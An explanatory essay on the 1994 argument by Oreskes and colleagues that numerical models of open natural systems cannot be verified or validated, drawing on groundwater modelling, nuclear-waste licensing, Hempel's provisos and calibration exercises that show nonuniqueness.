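# The argument that numerical models of open natural systems cannot be verified or validated

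## Groundwater models and the demand that they be validated

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994) that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, because natural systems are never closed and because different models can produce the same results. They wrote that agreement with measurements lends a model only partial support, and that the model's predictions always remain open to question.

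Here, a numerical model is a set of equations that a computer solves for a particular place, using numbers that describe it. Governments rely on such models to forecast climate, estimate oil reserves and judge whether buried waste will stay where it is. The dispute over whether anyone can prove these models right started among groundwater scientists while the United States was looking for somewhere to put its nuclear waste. Most of the 1994 paper's examples come from hydrology and geochemistry.

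### How a groundwater model works

Groundwater fills the pores and cracks of an aquifer, a body of rock or sediment that lets water through. Hydrologists most often measure hydraulic head, the level to which water rises in a well. Water flows from high head to low, and two principles are enough to describe the flow.

One is Darcy's law, which the French engineer Henry Darcy found in the 1850s by running water through columns of sand: the flow is proportional to the slope of the head. If the aquifer is roughly a single flat layer, the flow through each metre of its width is

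$$q = -T\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

where $h$ is the head and $T$ is the transmissivity, a measure of how readily the full thickness of the aquifer passes water, in square metres per day. If $T$ is 200 and the head drops by one metre per kilometre, each metre of width carries 0.2 cubic metres a day. The other principle is mass balance: water that enters a block of aquifer and does not leave it must still be there. Applying both to a very small block gives the groundwater flow equation:

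$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(T\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)+\frac{\partial}{\partial y}\left(T\frac{\partial h}{\partial y}\right)+R=S\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial t}$$

The first two terms are the net flow into the block from its neighbours. $R$ is the rain that seeps down, minus the water that wells pump out. The right-hand side is the change in storage, where $S$ is the volume of water that each square metre of aquifer takes in when the head rises by a metre.

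This equation is the same in Nevada and in Sweden, so the modeller has to supply everything particular to a site. The modeller starts with a conceptual model, an account of which layers, boundaries and processes matter. For example, a modeller may decide before any calculation that a bed of clay seals the aquifer from below. Next the modeller divides the area into a grid, with cells from a few metres to some kilometres across, and gives each cell its parameters, here $T$ and $S$. The edges of the grid need boundary conditions, such as a fixed head along a lake or no flow across a wall of tight rock. A computer program then turns the flow equation into one water balance per cell and solves all the balances together to find the head in every cell. Hydrologists call this program the code, to distinguish it from the model of a particular site, and the same code can be used for hundreds of sites.

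Good parameters are hard to obtain because most come from wells, which are expensive to drill. A US National Research Council committee also warned in 1990, in *Issues in the Development and Use of Models*, that the properties of the ground at one spot may reveal little about conditions a few metres away. Heads are much easier to measure, so modellers calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces heads measured in the past.

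Van der Heijde (1992), in *Ground-Water Modeling Issues in Ground-Water Development*, described the routine for a conference on groundwater law. The modeller starts from the best available estimates, runs the model, compares computed heads with observed ones, raises or lowers the transmissivity in some zone, and runs it again. A common measure of the misfit is the root mean squared error,

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_{m,i}-h_{s,i}\right)^2}$$

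where $h_m$ is a measured head, $h_s$ the simulated head at the same point and $n$ the number of measurements. (A plain average of the errors would mislead, since positive and negative ones cancel.) Automatic procedures search for the parameters that make the squared errors smallest. When people do the job by hand, van der Heijde noted, the stopping point depends among other things on the budget and on the "patience of modeler (or manager)".

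One of van der Heijde's examples, a US Geological Survey model of the aquifer around Elkhart, Indiana, shows how loosely measurements can constrain a model. For one stretch of the Elkhart River, the model put the groundwater entering the river at 8.9 cubic feet per second. After an allowance for error, the field measurements were consistent with anything from a gain of 9.9 to a loss of 34.9, so they did not settle whether the river gained water there. The choice of parameters also mattered, since halving the transmissivity throughout the model cut the computed flow into the area's rivers from 266 to 169 cubic feet per second.

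Once the fit is good enough, the modeller keeps the parameters fixed, changes the conditions (for example, by adding a new well field or assuming a drier climate), and runs the model forward to produce a forecast. For a waste site, the modeller also calculates how the moving water carries dissolved contaminants.

### Why regulators wanted proof

*A Broad View of Model Validation* (Tsang, 1989) gave two reasons why modelling a nuclear waste repository is more demanding than modelling a dam or an oil field. First, the safety assessment has to predict very low concentrations of radioactive material carried over kilometres and thousands of years. Second, data on the site will always be sparse, because drilling too many boreholes could damage the rock that is supposed to hold the waste.

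In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set up a process for choosing a repository site. In February 1983 the Department of Energy named nine candidates, including Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which became the main subject of the argument about models. Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991), in *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment*, described the difficulty for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would decide whether to grant a licence. The department would need to show with "reasonable assurance" that the waste posed no undue risk across more than 100 square kilometres for 10,000 to 100,000 years. No experiment runs that long, so the case would rest on models, and the commission would have to judge whether they were credible. Under its rules, applicants already had to support their models with field and laboratory tests, monitoring data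 and studies of natural analogues, such as uranium deposits from which radioactive elements have been migrating through rock for a very long time. The debate over the standard of proof was under way before anyone had applied for a licence. According to the National Academies, the commission had received no application for such a repository in 1990 and expected none before 1995.

Davis and colleagues also cited a legal precedent, *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), an air pollution case decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. In 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited the sulphur dioxide from two power plants near Cleveland, on the shore of Lake Erie. In 1980, relying on a computer model named CRSTER, it relaxed the limits about fourfold, at one plant from 1.43 to 5.65 pounds per million BTUs of heat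 from the fuel. The agency had tested CRSTER at four other plants. Its own manual described the model as accurate within a factor of two, and the tests had found that CRSTER consistently underpredicted the second-highest daily concentration of the year. That concentration mattered because the national standard allowed only one day a year above the limit. Nobody had tested the model at the two Cleveland plants, although all sides seemed to agree that the lake affected how the smoke spread.

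The court ruled in February 1986 that relying on the model without such a test was arbitrary. The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed this in August and sent the matter back to the agency, adding that it did not insist "that all models be validated at all sites". By validation the judges meant comparing the model's predictions with monitored readings around the plants, which would take the agency a year or more. That is a reasonable request for a power plant, but no such comparison is possible for a repository over the period that matters. The ruling therefore established that agencies should test their models, but it did not settle what a test could prove about the next 10,000 years. Oreskes and colleagues asked what anyone may claim on the basis of the tests the law requires.

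### Competing senses of "verify" and "validate"

The agencies' own definitions of validation set a much higher standard than the judges had. The Department of Energy's environmental assessment of the Yucca Mountain site, *EA-0073* (1986), defined validation as determining that a code or model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Radioactive Waste Management Glossary* (1982) defined a model as validated once modellers had confirmed that it and its code "provide a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1984 definition used the phrase "correct representation".

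Nordstrom (2012) objected in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* that anyone who knew the actual processes well enough to check the model against them would not need the model. By 2007 the IAEA had changed "good" to "adequate" in its definition of validation and acknowledged "some controversy" over how far validation was possible, especially for the long-term movement of radioactive material.

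Engineers often use "validation" in a weaker sense. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) cite a common definition of it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. In this sense, accuracy is a matter of degree, and a model can pass for one use and fail for another. Much of the later disagreement comes from people using this sense to answer people who are using the official one.

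Oreskes and colleagues accept an even narrower use of "valid". A valid argument has no obvious errors of logic, and by analogy they would call a well-tested code valid if it is consistent and has no known flaws. Whether its results for an actual site are valid depends on the input values.

"Verify" is equally ambiguous. Oreskes and colleagues follow its Latin root, *verus* ("true"), so for them verifying a model means showing that it is true. In engineering it means showing that a code solves its equations correctly, usually by comparing its output with an exact solution for a simple case. TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation* teaches this sense, for example. Oreskes and colleagues consider this practice a critical step in writing a code, but they would rather call it benchmarking, because agreement between two mathematical solutions does not show that either describes the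 ground correctly.

Hydrologists also used "verification" in a sense of their own, to mean comparing a model with the part of the record that had not been used to calibrate it. The 1994 paper is scathing about this, arguing that modellers almost always have to adjust the parameters again during the comparison, which makes it further calibration. The usage survives in a groundwater dictionary from South Africa's Department of Water and Sanitation, where the entry "Model Verification" describes a model that has reproduced measured changes in the field as "ready for predictive simulations".

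### From a hydrology journal to *Science*

Model validation was already an organized international activity by the late 1980s. The Swedish nuclear inspectorate had begun planning an international comparison of codes in 1980, and a series of joint projects followed, including INTRACOIN, HYDROCOIN and INTRAVAL. Nordstrom, a geochemist at the US Geological Survey who worked on radioactive waste at the time, recalled hearing colleagues announce that their experiments had validated a model, without making clear what they meant.

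People inside these programmes had doubts too. Tsang wrote in 1989 that there was no such thing as a validated model "in the generic sense", only a model validated for a given process or site. Davis and colleagues, who took part in INTRAVAL, told the regulator that models of a repository's performance "can never be validated", but they kept the word "validation" as a name for the process of building confidence.

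In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, published in *Advances in Water Resources*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992) argued for abandoning the term "validation". They held that a model embodies scientific hypotheses, which tests can refute but never prove. As evidence, they used models of the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, bedded salts in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California. They defined validation as a guarantee "that a model is a correct representation of the physical world". Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, finds this definition of little help because "correct" is as vague as "valid". The standard it sets is demanding, but hardly more so than the agencies' own wording. Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues replied to Konikow and Bredehoeft in 1992 that validation exercises were essential.

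The paper quickly won official backing. In the US Geological Survey's *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04*, dated 5 February 1993, the office's acting chief encouraged everyone at the Survey who used groundwater models to read it, and wrote that its terminology "should be adopted" in their reports. Konikow and Bredehoeft had proposed replacing "validation" and "verification" with plainer terms, including model testing, model evaluation, benchmarking and history matching (in effect, calibration). The acting chief conceded that changing the words would not alter how much confidence any model deserved, though it might remind readers and modellers what that level of confidence was.

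In *Ground-water models*, an editorial in *Ground Water*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had argued that scientists can invalidate a theory but never validate it. They also warned that people who hear that a model is validated will take it to be correct, whatever caveats scientists attach.

The paper in *Science* followed on 4 February 1994. In it, Oreskes (a historian of science), Shrader-Frechette (a philosopher) and Belitz (a hydrologist) gave the hydrologists' complaint a general philosophical basis. They also extended it to geochemistry, meteorology and oceanography and then, in a single sentence, to "many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

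That July the Department of Energy held a two-and-a-half-day meeting in Denver to decide how to handle validation at Yucca Mountain. Nordstrom recalls that the participants agreed to stop using the word "validation", and that the most popular substitute was "confidence-building". Thirty years later, *White paper essays on model validation* (Lanyon, Davy and colleagues, 2024), written for Sweden's nuclear waste company, still discussed approaches to validation.

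### The argument in numbered form

Oreskes and colleagues do not number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To verify a model is to demonstrate that it is true. To validate it, in the official sense, is to demonstrate that it accurately represents the real system.
2. Nobody can demonstrate that a proposition is true except in a closed system, one in which we have established every component independently and know it to be correct.
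3. A numerical model of a natural system is never closed. Modellers know its parameters only in part, its grid averages away the finer detail, and the measurements that go into it already depend on assumptions.
4. More than one model can reproduce the same data. Two errors within a single model can also cancel out, and often nobody can tell that they have.
5. A match between prediction and data does not show that the model is true. "If the model is true, we will observe these heads" and "we observe these heads" do not together imply "the model is true"; to reason that way is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A match only confirms the model, meaning that it makes the model more probable.
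6. A model that fits the past may still fail in the future, because small errors in the inputs can grow over long periods and because the natural system can itself change. (Here the authors cite checks of old groundwater forecasts, many of which had turned out badly.)
7. Therefore nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, or validate it in the official sense. Scientists can confirm it to some degree and compare its performance with that of other models, and its main use is to guide further study.

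If the claim about open systems is sound, it is enough to establish the conclusion. The steps about rival models and the logic of confirmation are aimed at modellers who accept that claim but still hope that enough data will make up for it. The step about the future should matter most to regulators, because licensing a repository means judging how the site will behave over the next 10,000 years or more.

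## The first premise: natural systems are never closed

Oreskes and colleagues explain what they mean by "closed" with an example. Someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty and concludes that the statement was false. The visitor later learns that the speaker had left because of a death in the family. Oreskes and colleagues consider the statement incomplete rather than false, because it made no allowance for emergencies. They add in a note that it contained an implicit *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. The visitor's attempt to verify the statement failed "because the system was not closed".

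A groundwater forecast contains the same kind of clause. When a modeller predicts the water level in a well thirty years from now, the prediction is conditional: it applies if nobody drills a bigger well next door, if the clay underneath has no holes, and if many other conditions are met. The modeller could never list them all.

### Where the openness comes from

The most obvious gap is in the input data. A groundwater model needs a porosity and a hydraulic conductivity (how readily rock passes water) for every cell, but modellers have measurements for only a few cells. More drilling helps up to a point. Tsang had warned that boreholes can damage a repository site. Oreskes and colleagues add that closely spaced holes may change the properties the modeller wants to measure, and that knowing the head, the dissolved chemicals and the minerals perfectly in every cell "would be to mine out the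 region being modeled".

Hydrologists also lose detail when they treat rock as a continuum, a material with smooth average properties. Darcy's law gives the flow through a whole cross-section, grains included, but the water moves only through the pores. If each square metre of sandstone passes 0.1 cubic metres of water a day and a quarter of the rock is pore space, the water advances 0.4 metres a day on average, and some of it moves much faster through the wider channels. The average is good enough for planning a water supply, but a contaminant first arrives along the fastest path, which the model represents only crudely, through a parameter for how much the contaminant spreads out.

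Measurements often come at the wrong scale as well. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, give the example of soil conductivity. Field workers measure it on samples from a small area, the values can vary by an order of magnitude over short distances, and the model may need a single figure for a whole river catchment. Averaging the samples is no cure, because conductivities do not combine by simple addition. Suppose a cell contains two beds of equal thickness with conductivities of 1 and 100 metres per day. For water flowing along the beds, the cell behaves like uniform rock with a conductivity of 50.5, the ordinary average. Water flowing across them has to get through the tight bed, and the effective value is

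$$K=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{100}}\approx 2$$

Even with perfect measurements of both beds, a modeller who doesn't know how the beds lie and which way the water moves could be wrong about their combined conductivity by a factor of 25. Pumping tests measure conductivity over a larger volume, but nobody has one for every cell in the model.

The data contain assumptions too. Geochemists who model reactions between water and rock commonly assume that the minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water, although many rocks show signs of disequilibrium. They often lack data on reaction rates, so they assume the rates do not matter. They may also treat a mineral of mixed composition as pure, even when they know this is somewhat wrong. Instrument readings of a mineral's composition also depend on corrections for interfering signals and for the rest of the sample. Oreskes and colleagues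 write that "to call this bad modeling is to miss the point," because data are never complete and nobody can be certain which inferences are good.

Modellers sometimes leave out a process because they think it unimportant. Bokulich and Oreskes call doubts about which processes to include "closure uncertainties", and give the ozone layer as an example. Before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered in 1985, modellers considered reactions among gases but left out multiphase reactions, such as those that gases undergo on the surfaces of airborne particles. Chemists regarded these reactions as arcane. Leaving them out was equivalent to assuming they had no effect, and the models drastically underpredicted how fast the ozone would disappear.

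Finally, some conditions do not yet exist when the modeller builds the model. Rainfall may shift, or a town may grow and start pumping. Oreskes and colleagues consider changes in a site's geology "almost certain" on the timescale of a nuclear waste repository.

### Three meanings of "closed"

These gaps are real, but "open" may not be a good name for all of them. "Closed" has three senses in the argument, and a system can be closed in one sense and open in another.

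In the formal sense, a system is closed if everything in it follows from fixed definitions. Arithmetic is closed in this way, and so is a computer program considered purely as a set of rules for manipulating symbols. Oreskes (2003), in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, warns that statements in geometry can depend on unstated assumptions. When people say that a straight line is the shortest distance between two points, they are assuming a flat surface. On a globe, the shortest route is an arc of a great circle.

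In the second sense, a system is closed if we have identified every relevant condition and know each one. Oreskes and colleagues rely on this sense when they restrict verification to systems whose components "are established independently and are known to be correct".

Physicists and engineers usually use "closed" in a different sense, to describe a system that exchanges nothing with its surroundings. In *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) start from a definition that rules out any exchange of energy, information or matter, though they note that in biology and the natural sciences a closed system may still exchange energy. They write that arguably only the entire universe meets the strict definition. Even that is uncertain according to *The Open Systems View* (2021), since the universe need not be closed just because our best cosmological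 models describe it that way.

A system can be completely known without being physically isolated, and vice versa. A water tank with a meter on every pipe exchanges water with its surroundings, yet its owner can know everything needed to predict the level. A sealed drum of unlabelled waste exchanges almost nothing, but nobody can say what is happening inside. An aquifer gains rain and loses water to wells. The flow equation has a term for this exchange, $R$, but nobody knows its exact value, now or in the future.

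Oreskes and colleagues move between these senses without saying so. They start from symbolic logic, where "closed" is a formal notion, then say that natural systems are never closed, which sounds like a claim about physical exchange. Most of their evidence, however, concerns what modellers know, and they conclude from it that the assumptions embedded in the data "render the system open". An assumption about reaction rates can affect only what someone knows about an aquifer, not whether the aquifer itself is open. In 2003 Oreskes applied the word "open" directly to models ("All models are open systems") while repeating that natural systems are never closed.

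Economists have had similar trouble with the word. In *The meaning of open systems*, Chick and Dow (2005) tried to clarify a debate in which people used "openness" and "closure" in different ways, both about the world and about theories of it. Critical realists, a school of philosophers and economists, use yet another definition. Fleetwood explains in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems* that they call a part of the world closed if it shows regularities of the form "whenever x, then y". Experimenters can often produce such regularities artificially.

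The premise is strongest in the sense that concerns knowledge. In the physical sense it is true but gives the argument little support, because a model can account for exchanges that the modeller knows about. The formal sense does not apply to physical things such as rocks.

### The mistake about logic

The appeal to symbolic logic does not work, because if p entails q and p is true, then q is true by the meaning of "entails", with no further condition. Oreskes and colleagues add a condition, writing that q holds "if and only if the system that this formalism represents is closed". Oreskes repeated the claim in 2003.

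New facts also cannot make a valid deduction invalid. In the earlier example of Darcy's law, a flow of 0.2 cubic metres a day followed from the slope of the head and a transmissivity of 200 throughout the aquifer. If a driller finds a buried channel of gravel there, the deduction is still valid, but its premise that the transmissivity is 200 everywhere is false.

The rain example fails in the same way. Taken literally, the statement was false, because it rained and the speaker did not stay home. The paper defends it as a true statement of intent, but the visitor was checking what happened, not what the speaker intended. If we write out the hidden clause ("if it rains and there is no emergency, I will stay home"), the statement can be true, because its condition was not met that day. A true premise does not entail a false conclusion on either reading.

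The "only if" half of the claim fails too, since a forecast about a thoroughly open system can still come true.

The rest of the argument does not need this claim. One can instead treat a prediction as a valid deduction from the model together with a set of auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions about parameters, measurements and outside influences that make the model applicable to a site. No one can show that these assumptions are all true, or that they include everything that matters, so no one can prove that the prediction is correct. This version requires no unusual claim about logic.

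### Hempel's provisos

In *Provisoes* (1988), the philosopher Carl Hempel had made nearly the same point six years earlier. Hempel's simplest example is a bar magnet. Break it in two, hang the pieces close together on long threads at the same height, and the theory of magnetism seems to imply that they will swing into a straight line. They may not, if there is another strong magnet in the room or a draught. Nothing in the theory says that such disturbances are absent, so the prediction needs an extra premise to that effect, which Hempel calls a proviso. With the letters changed, the schema is

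$$(P \land C \land L) \Rightarrow E$$

where $L$ is the theory, $C$ describes the starting conditions, $E$ is the predicted event, and $P$ is the proviso that nothing outside $C$ affects the outcome. For two stars orbiting each other, $P$ has to exclude friction, electric and magnetic forces, radiation pressure and, Hempel adds, "any telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences".

Hempel thought it unhelpful to call this a *ceteris paribus* clause ("What other things, and equal to what?") and preferred to call it an assumption of completeness. The proviso is that $C$ is "the whole truth about the relevant circumstances", not that $C$ is true.

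This distinction sorts the sources of openness. Unknown conductivities and faulty instrument corrections are problems with $C$. Averaging over the pores affects $L$, because it makes the model's law only an approximation. The missing ozone reactions, the unforeseen new well and the assumption that reaction speeds do not matter are failures of $P$. Oreskes and colleagues call all of this openness, but the remedies differ. Better measurements improve $C$, but measuring everything on the list, however precisely, cannot show that the list is complete.

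Hempel thought a modeller could not avoid the problem by predicting only what will probably happen, because the theory of magnetism, for example, contains no law about how often draughts occur. Likewise, the groundwater flow equation does not specify how often a bed of clay has a hole in it. A modeller can estimate that frequency from other sites, but then has to assume that the site being modelled is like them.

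Hempel also held that even a comprehensive set of theoretical principles implies nothing about a particular case without the further assumption that nothing else is interfering. He thought this problem went beyond the familiar point that a hypothesis can be tested only together with background theory.

Scientists can also abuse provisos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. The physicist Robert Millikan used the same defence when Felix Ehrenhaft reported electric charges smaller than Millikan's supposed minimum. Millikan suggested dust on the oil drops, evaporation and weakening batteries, but no one fully traced the cause. Other experiments eventually favoured Millikan. Hempel warned that scientists cannot routinely blame unspecified disturbances, because a theory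 protected this way would no longer predict anything. The speaker in the rain example could likewise excuse any absence by claiming an emergency.

Hempel suggested that, in practice, scientists check only for the kinds of disturbance included in accepted theories, so they look for stray magnetic fields but not for telekinesis. This is sensible, and it is hard to see an alternative, but scientists can still miss disturbances that those theories leave out, as the ozone modellers did when they followed the accepted chemistry of their day.

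### Some systems are more open than others

The repaired premise covers much more than groundwater, and critics have objected to its breadth. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* (2007) quotes Sterman, who held that any theory is "underdetermined and thus unverifiable", however simple its equations. It then dismisses the sweeping conclusion that most complex systems are inherently unpredictable as having "basically no practical value". Its counterexample is a class of simple computer-generated patterns. Nobody can predict these in full detail without running every step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that some become predictable at a coarser level of description. Ricky Rood, a climate scientist, objected on a blog that if validation meant establishing absolute truth, most of biology and medicine could not be validated either.

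Neither objection disputes that natural systems are open, and Oreskes and colleagues had already accepted the general conclusion, writing that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind". The breadth of the premise does not refute it, but it does make the premise less useful to a regulator. A regulator needs to know why an eclipse table deserves more trust than a forecast for a waste repository, and the fact that both systems are open does not explain the difference.

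Confidence in a model comes in degrees, so it is useful to ask how open each system is. The 1994 paper had reason to treat closure as all or nothing, because it was concerned with proof, and a proof with one unestablished premise is not a proof. In 2003 Oreskes wrote that the less we know about a system, the more open our model of it will be, and that an open model is not necessarily a bad one. Even poker, a standard example of a closed system, is open in real life, since the odds depend on an honest dealer.

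Critical realists offer the solar system as an example of a closed system, but Mearman (2006) argues that it fails their own conditions for closure, and that sorting systems into open and closed ignores the degrees in between. Astronomers nevertheless predict solar eclipses to the minute. Oreskes explains that they can do so because only three bodies matter, their sizes do not change noticeably, and people have been recording the motions of the planets for millennia. But the solar system was not closed enough for predicting the path of Uranus before anyone knew about Neptune. How open a system is therefore depends partly on what we want to predict and how precisely.

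A laboratory column of sand, like the ones Darcy used, is far less open than an aquifer. The experimenter chooses the sand, sets the head at both ends and collects the water that comes out, so a leak shows up as missing water. The experimenter can also take the column apart and pack another, which is impossible with an aquifer, but must still assume that the controls work. This control has a drawback, because what holds in the laboratory may not hold outside. Bokulich and Oreskes mention scale models of rivers in which fine sand stands in for gravel. The fine grains can stick together, and this cohesion then dominates the model's behaviour, although it is negligible in the real river.

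The makers of an engineered device, such as a pump, choose its parts, can test many copies until they break, and can state the temperatures and pressures at which it will work. They know most of the relevant conditions because they set them. Shadab and colleagues point out that engineers get useful results, in thermodynamics for example, by treating systems as closed even though they are not strictly so. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how people will use the device, since someone may, for example, run the pump on seawater.

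Modellers cannot close a natural system such as an aquifer by adding detail to the model, because every new process needs parameters that somebody has to measure. Oreskes cites a 1973 study by O'Neill of models that track radioactive material through ecosystems. Adding variables reduced the bias from any single variable, but the measurement errors accumulated and made the predictions more uncertain. As a model becomes more realistic, it becomes harder to tell whether a test of it means anything, a problem Oreskes calls the "complexity paradox."

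Further work can reduce some of the openness. More boreholes narrow the range of plausible transmissivities, and laboratory measurements of reaction rates can replace the assumption of equilibrium. But drilling at a repository site today cannot show where people will sink wells in 8,000 years.

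## The second premise: different models fit the same measurements

Oreskes and colleagues argue that more than one model can produce the same output, so even a good set of measurements may not identify the right model of an aquifer. Scientists call this nonuniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. Groundwater modellers routinely encounter it because they usually calibrate their models to hydraulic heads.

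### Two aquifers with the same water levels

Take an aquifer 4,000 metres long with a lake at each end, both at the same level. Rain seeps in evenly along its length and drains out to the lakes, so the water table forms a mound that is highest in the middle. In a steady state nothing goes into storage, and the groundwater flow equation reduces to

$$T\frac{d^2h}{dx^2}+w=0$$

where $w$ is the recharge in metres a day. If $L$ is the length of the aquifer and we measure heads upwards from the lakes, the solution is

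$$h(x)=\frac{w\,x\,(L-x)}{2T}$$

which gives a head of $wL^2/(8T)$ at the midpoint.

Suppose one modeller assumes a recharge $w$ of 0.0005 metres a day and a transmissivity $T$ of 200 square metres a day, and another doubles both numbers. Both models put the water table 5 metres above the lakes at the midpoint. They also give the same height everywhere else, because the solution depends only on the ratio of $w$ to $T$. Measuring the water table in more wells would therefore not help anyone choose between them.

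Now a town drills a line of wells along the middle and pumps out $q = 1$ cubic metre a day for each metre of the aquifer's width. Pumping changes the flow on each side of the wells by $q/2$ over a distance of $L/2$, so by Darcy's law the water table at the wells eventually drops by $qL/(4T)$. The low-recharge model forecasts a drop of 5 metres, to the level of the lakes, and the high-recharge model forecasts a drop of 2.5 metres.

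Measuring the outflow would distinguish the two models. Before the pumping starts, all the recharge leaves through the two ends, so each end discharges $wL/2$, which is 1 cubic metre a day per metre of width in the low-recharge model and 2 in the high-recharge model. The measurement has to be accurate to within about a third, which is difficult. At Elkhart, field measurements could not even establish whether the river was gaining or losing water.

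Some forecasts don't depend on which of the two models is used. If the climate became wetter and recharge rose by a tenth, for example, both would put the midpoint at 5.5 metres. Nonuniqueness is a problem only when models that fit the data give different results for something people need to know.

### Freyberg's student exercise

This problem is hard to study in real aquifers because nobody knows the right answer. For *An exercise in ground-water model calibration and prediction* (1988), David Freyberg avoided this difficulty by giving nine groups of graduate students a simulated aquifer. Hunt, Fienen and White (2019) describe the exercise and repeat it with modern software in *Revisiting “An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction” After 30 Years*.

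Freyberg's aquifer was a single layer of 705 cells, each 250 metres square, with a river running through it and six pumping wells. The students knew its outline, its boundary conditions, the pumping rates and how the river exchanged water with the ground. They also had error-free heads from 16 observation wells. They did not know the recharge rate or the hydraulic conductivities, and they knew the aquifer's thickness only at the wells. After calibrating their models, they had to forecast the heads in the pumping wells after a new lining in the river channel made it a hundred times harder for water to pass between river and aquifer.

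All the groups reproduced the observed heads well, with root mean squared errors of 0.06 to 0.37 metres. Their forecasts were off by 1.26 to 7.96 metres, and forecast accuracy was unrelated to how well a group had fitted the data. The group with the best forecast had divided the aquifer into a few uniform zones, while the group with the worst had adjusted the conductivity block by block and achieved the closest local fit. Nine groups working by hand are a small sample, but their forecasts were wrong despite advantages that working hydrologists never have.

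Hunt and colleagues began with the simplest version, which had one conductivity for the whole aquifer and one recharge rate. Although they had sixteen measurements for only two unknowns, the software gave a different answer each time they started it from a different guess. Over four runs, the conductivity ranged from 9.4 to 13.2 metres a day and the recharge from 0.00023 to 0.00032, with almost exactly the same fit. The true recharge was 0.00014, and the true conductivities averaged 6.7. In every run, though, the conductivity was 40,000 to 41,300 times the recharge, because the heads determined little beyond this ratio, as in the aquifer between two lakes.

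Then they added a single measurement of flow near the downstream end of the aquifer. Every starting guess now led to the same answer. When they used the true value of the flow, the estimated recharge was within 0.2% of the true value, and the forecasts were more accurate than those of every student group. The fit to the heads became slightly worse.

| Model | Error in fitted heads (m) | Error in forecast heads (m) |
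|---|---|---|
| Nine student groups, 1988 | 0.06–0.37 | 1.26–7.96 |
| One conductivity, heads only | 0.48–0.49 | 2.52–4.11 |
| One conductivity, heads and one flow | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 70 conductivities, preference for uniform rock | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| 70 conductivities, no preference | 0.00 | 1.32 |

The last two rows come from a more flexible model, in which the software could set the conductivity separately at 70 points. This gave the model far more unknowns than measurements, so Hunt and colleagues set the software to favour uniform rock where the measurements did not indicate variation. This version made the best forecasts. Without that setting, the software fitted the measurements even more closely, with an error too small to show at two decimal places. But its conductivities ranged from 0.94 to 32.5 metres a day, while the true ones ranged from 2.6 to 10.4, and its forecasts were slightly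 worse than those of the best student group.

This overfitting came from an error in the model. Hunt and colleagues had estimated the shape of the aquifer's base from the 16 wells where the students knew it, and the software distorted the conductivities to make up for the error in that estimate. Modellers usually blame this kind of overfitting on noise in the measurements, but these measurements had no noise.

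Freyberg's 1988 results seemed to favour models with few parameters, but in the rerun Hunt and colleagues found that models with many parameters did best if the modeller also applied some geological judgement. The rerun supports the other lesson of the 1988 exercise, that the model with the closest fit is not necessarily the one to trust. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the students is unfair, because the students never had the flow measurement. In the field, that measurement would also contain error.

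They also checked the error bars. Three of the six true outcomes lay outside the 95% range calculated for the model with one conductivity, but all six lay inside the ranges for the flexible models. The model with one conductivity could only represent uniform rock, so the calculation treated uniformity as certain. An error bar therefore covers only the uncertainties that the modeller has included as adjustable numbers.

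### Errors that cancel

Oreskes and colleagues single out one form of nonuniqueness, in which two wrong assumptions offset each other and "a faulty model may appear to be correct". In the rerun, for example, the simple model's base was about two metres too low on average, which made the aquifer too thick and led the software to estimate a conductivity 20% below the true average. Transmissivity is conductivity multiplied by thickness, so the two errors largely cancelled.

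For forecasting heads, this did little damage. When Hunt and colleagues gave the flexible model a more realistic base, its forecast error fell only from 0.30 to 0.29 metres. They warn that other forecasts, such as how long water takes to travel, may suffer more, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an aquifer is 20 metres thick with a conductivity of 10 metres a day, and a modeller believes it is 40 metres thick with a conductivity of 5. The transmissivity is 200 either way, so the heads are the same and so is the total flow. But the speed of the water is

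$$v=\frac{K}{n}\times\text{slope of the head}$$

where $K$ is the conductivity and $n$ is the share of the rock that is pore space. If a quarter of the rock is pore space and the head drops by one metre per kilometre, the water really moves 0.04 metres a day, while in the model it moves 0.02. A contaminant that the modeller expects at a well one kilometre away in 137 years will get there in 68.

The outflow measurement that distinguished the two lake models cannot distinguish these two versions, because both discharge the same amount. To tell them apart, someone would have to drill to the bottom of the aquifer, or put a tracer in the water and time it.

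Errors in recharge can go unnoticed in the same way. Durbin (1983), in *Application of Gauss Algorithm and Monte Carlo Simulation*, imagines an aquifer with the same transmissivity throughout, where the water table is steeper in some places only because recharge and pumping vary. A modeller who has the recharge slightly wrong will attribute part of that variation to the rock. Calibration will then give the wrong transmissivities, which will introduce errors into the forecasts. Durbin, who was modelling part of California's upper Coachella Valley, warned that the fit to the data is a poor guide to such errors, and suggested repeating the calibration many times with randomly altered recharge to see how much the forecasts change. This works if the modeller has a fair idea of how wrong the recharge could be.

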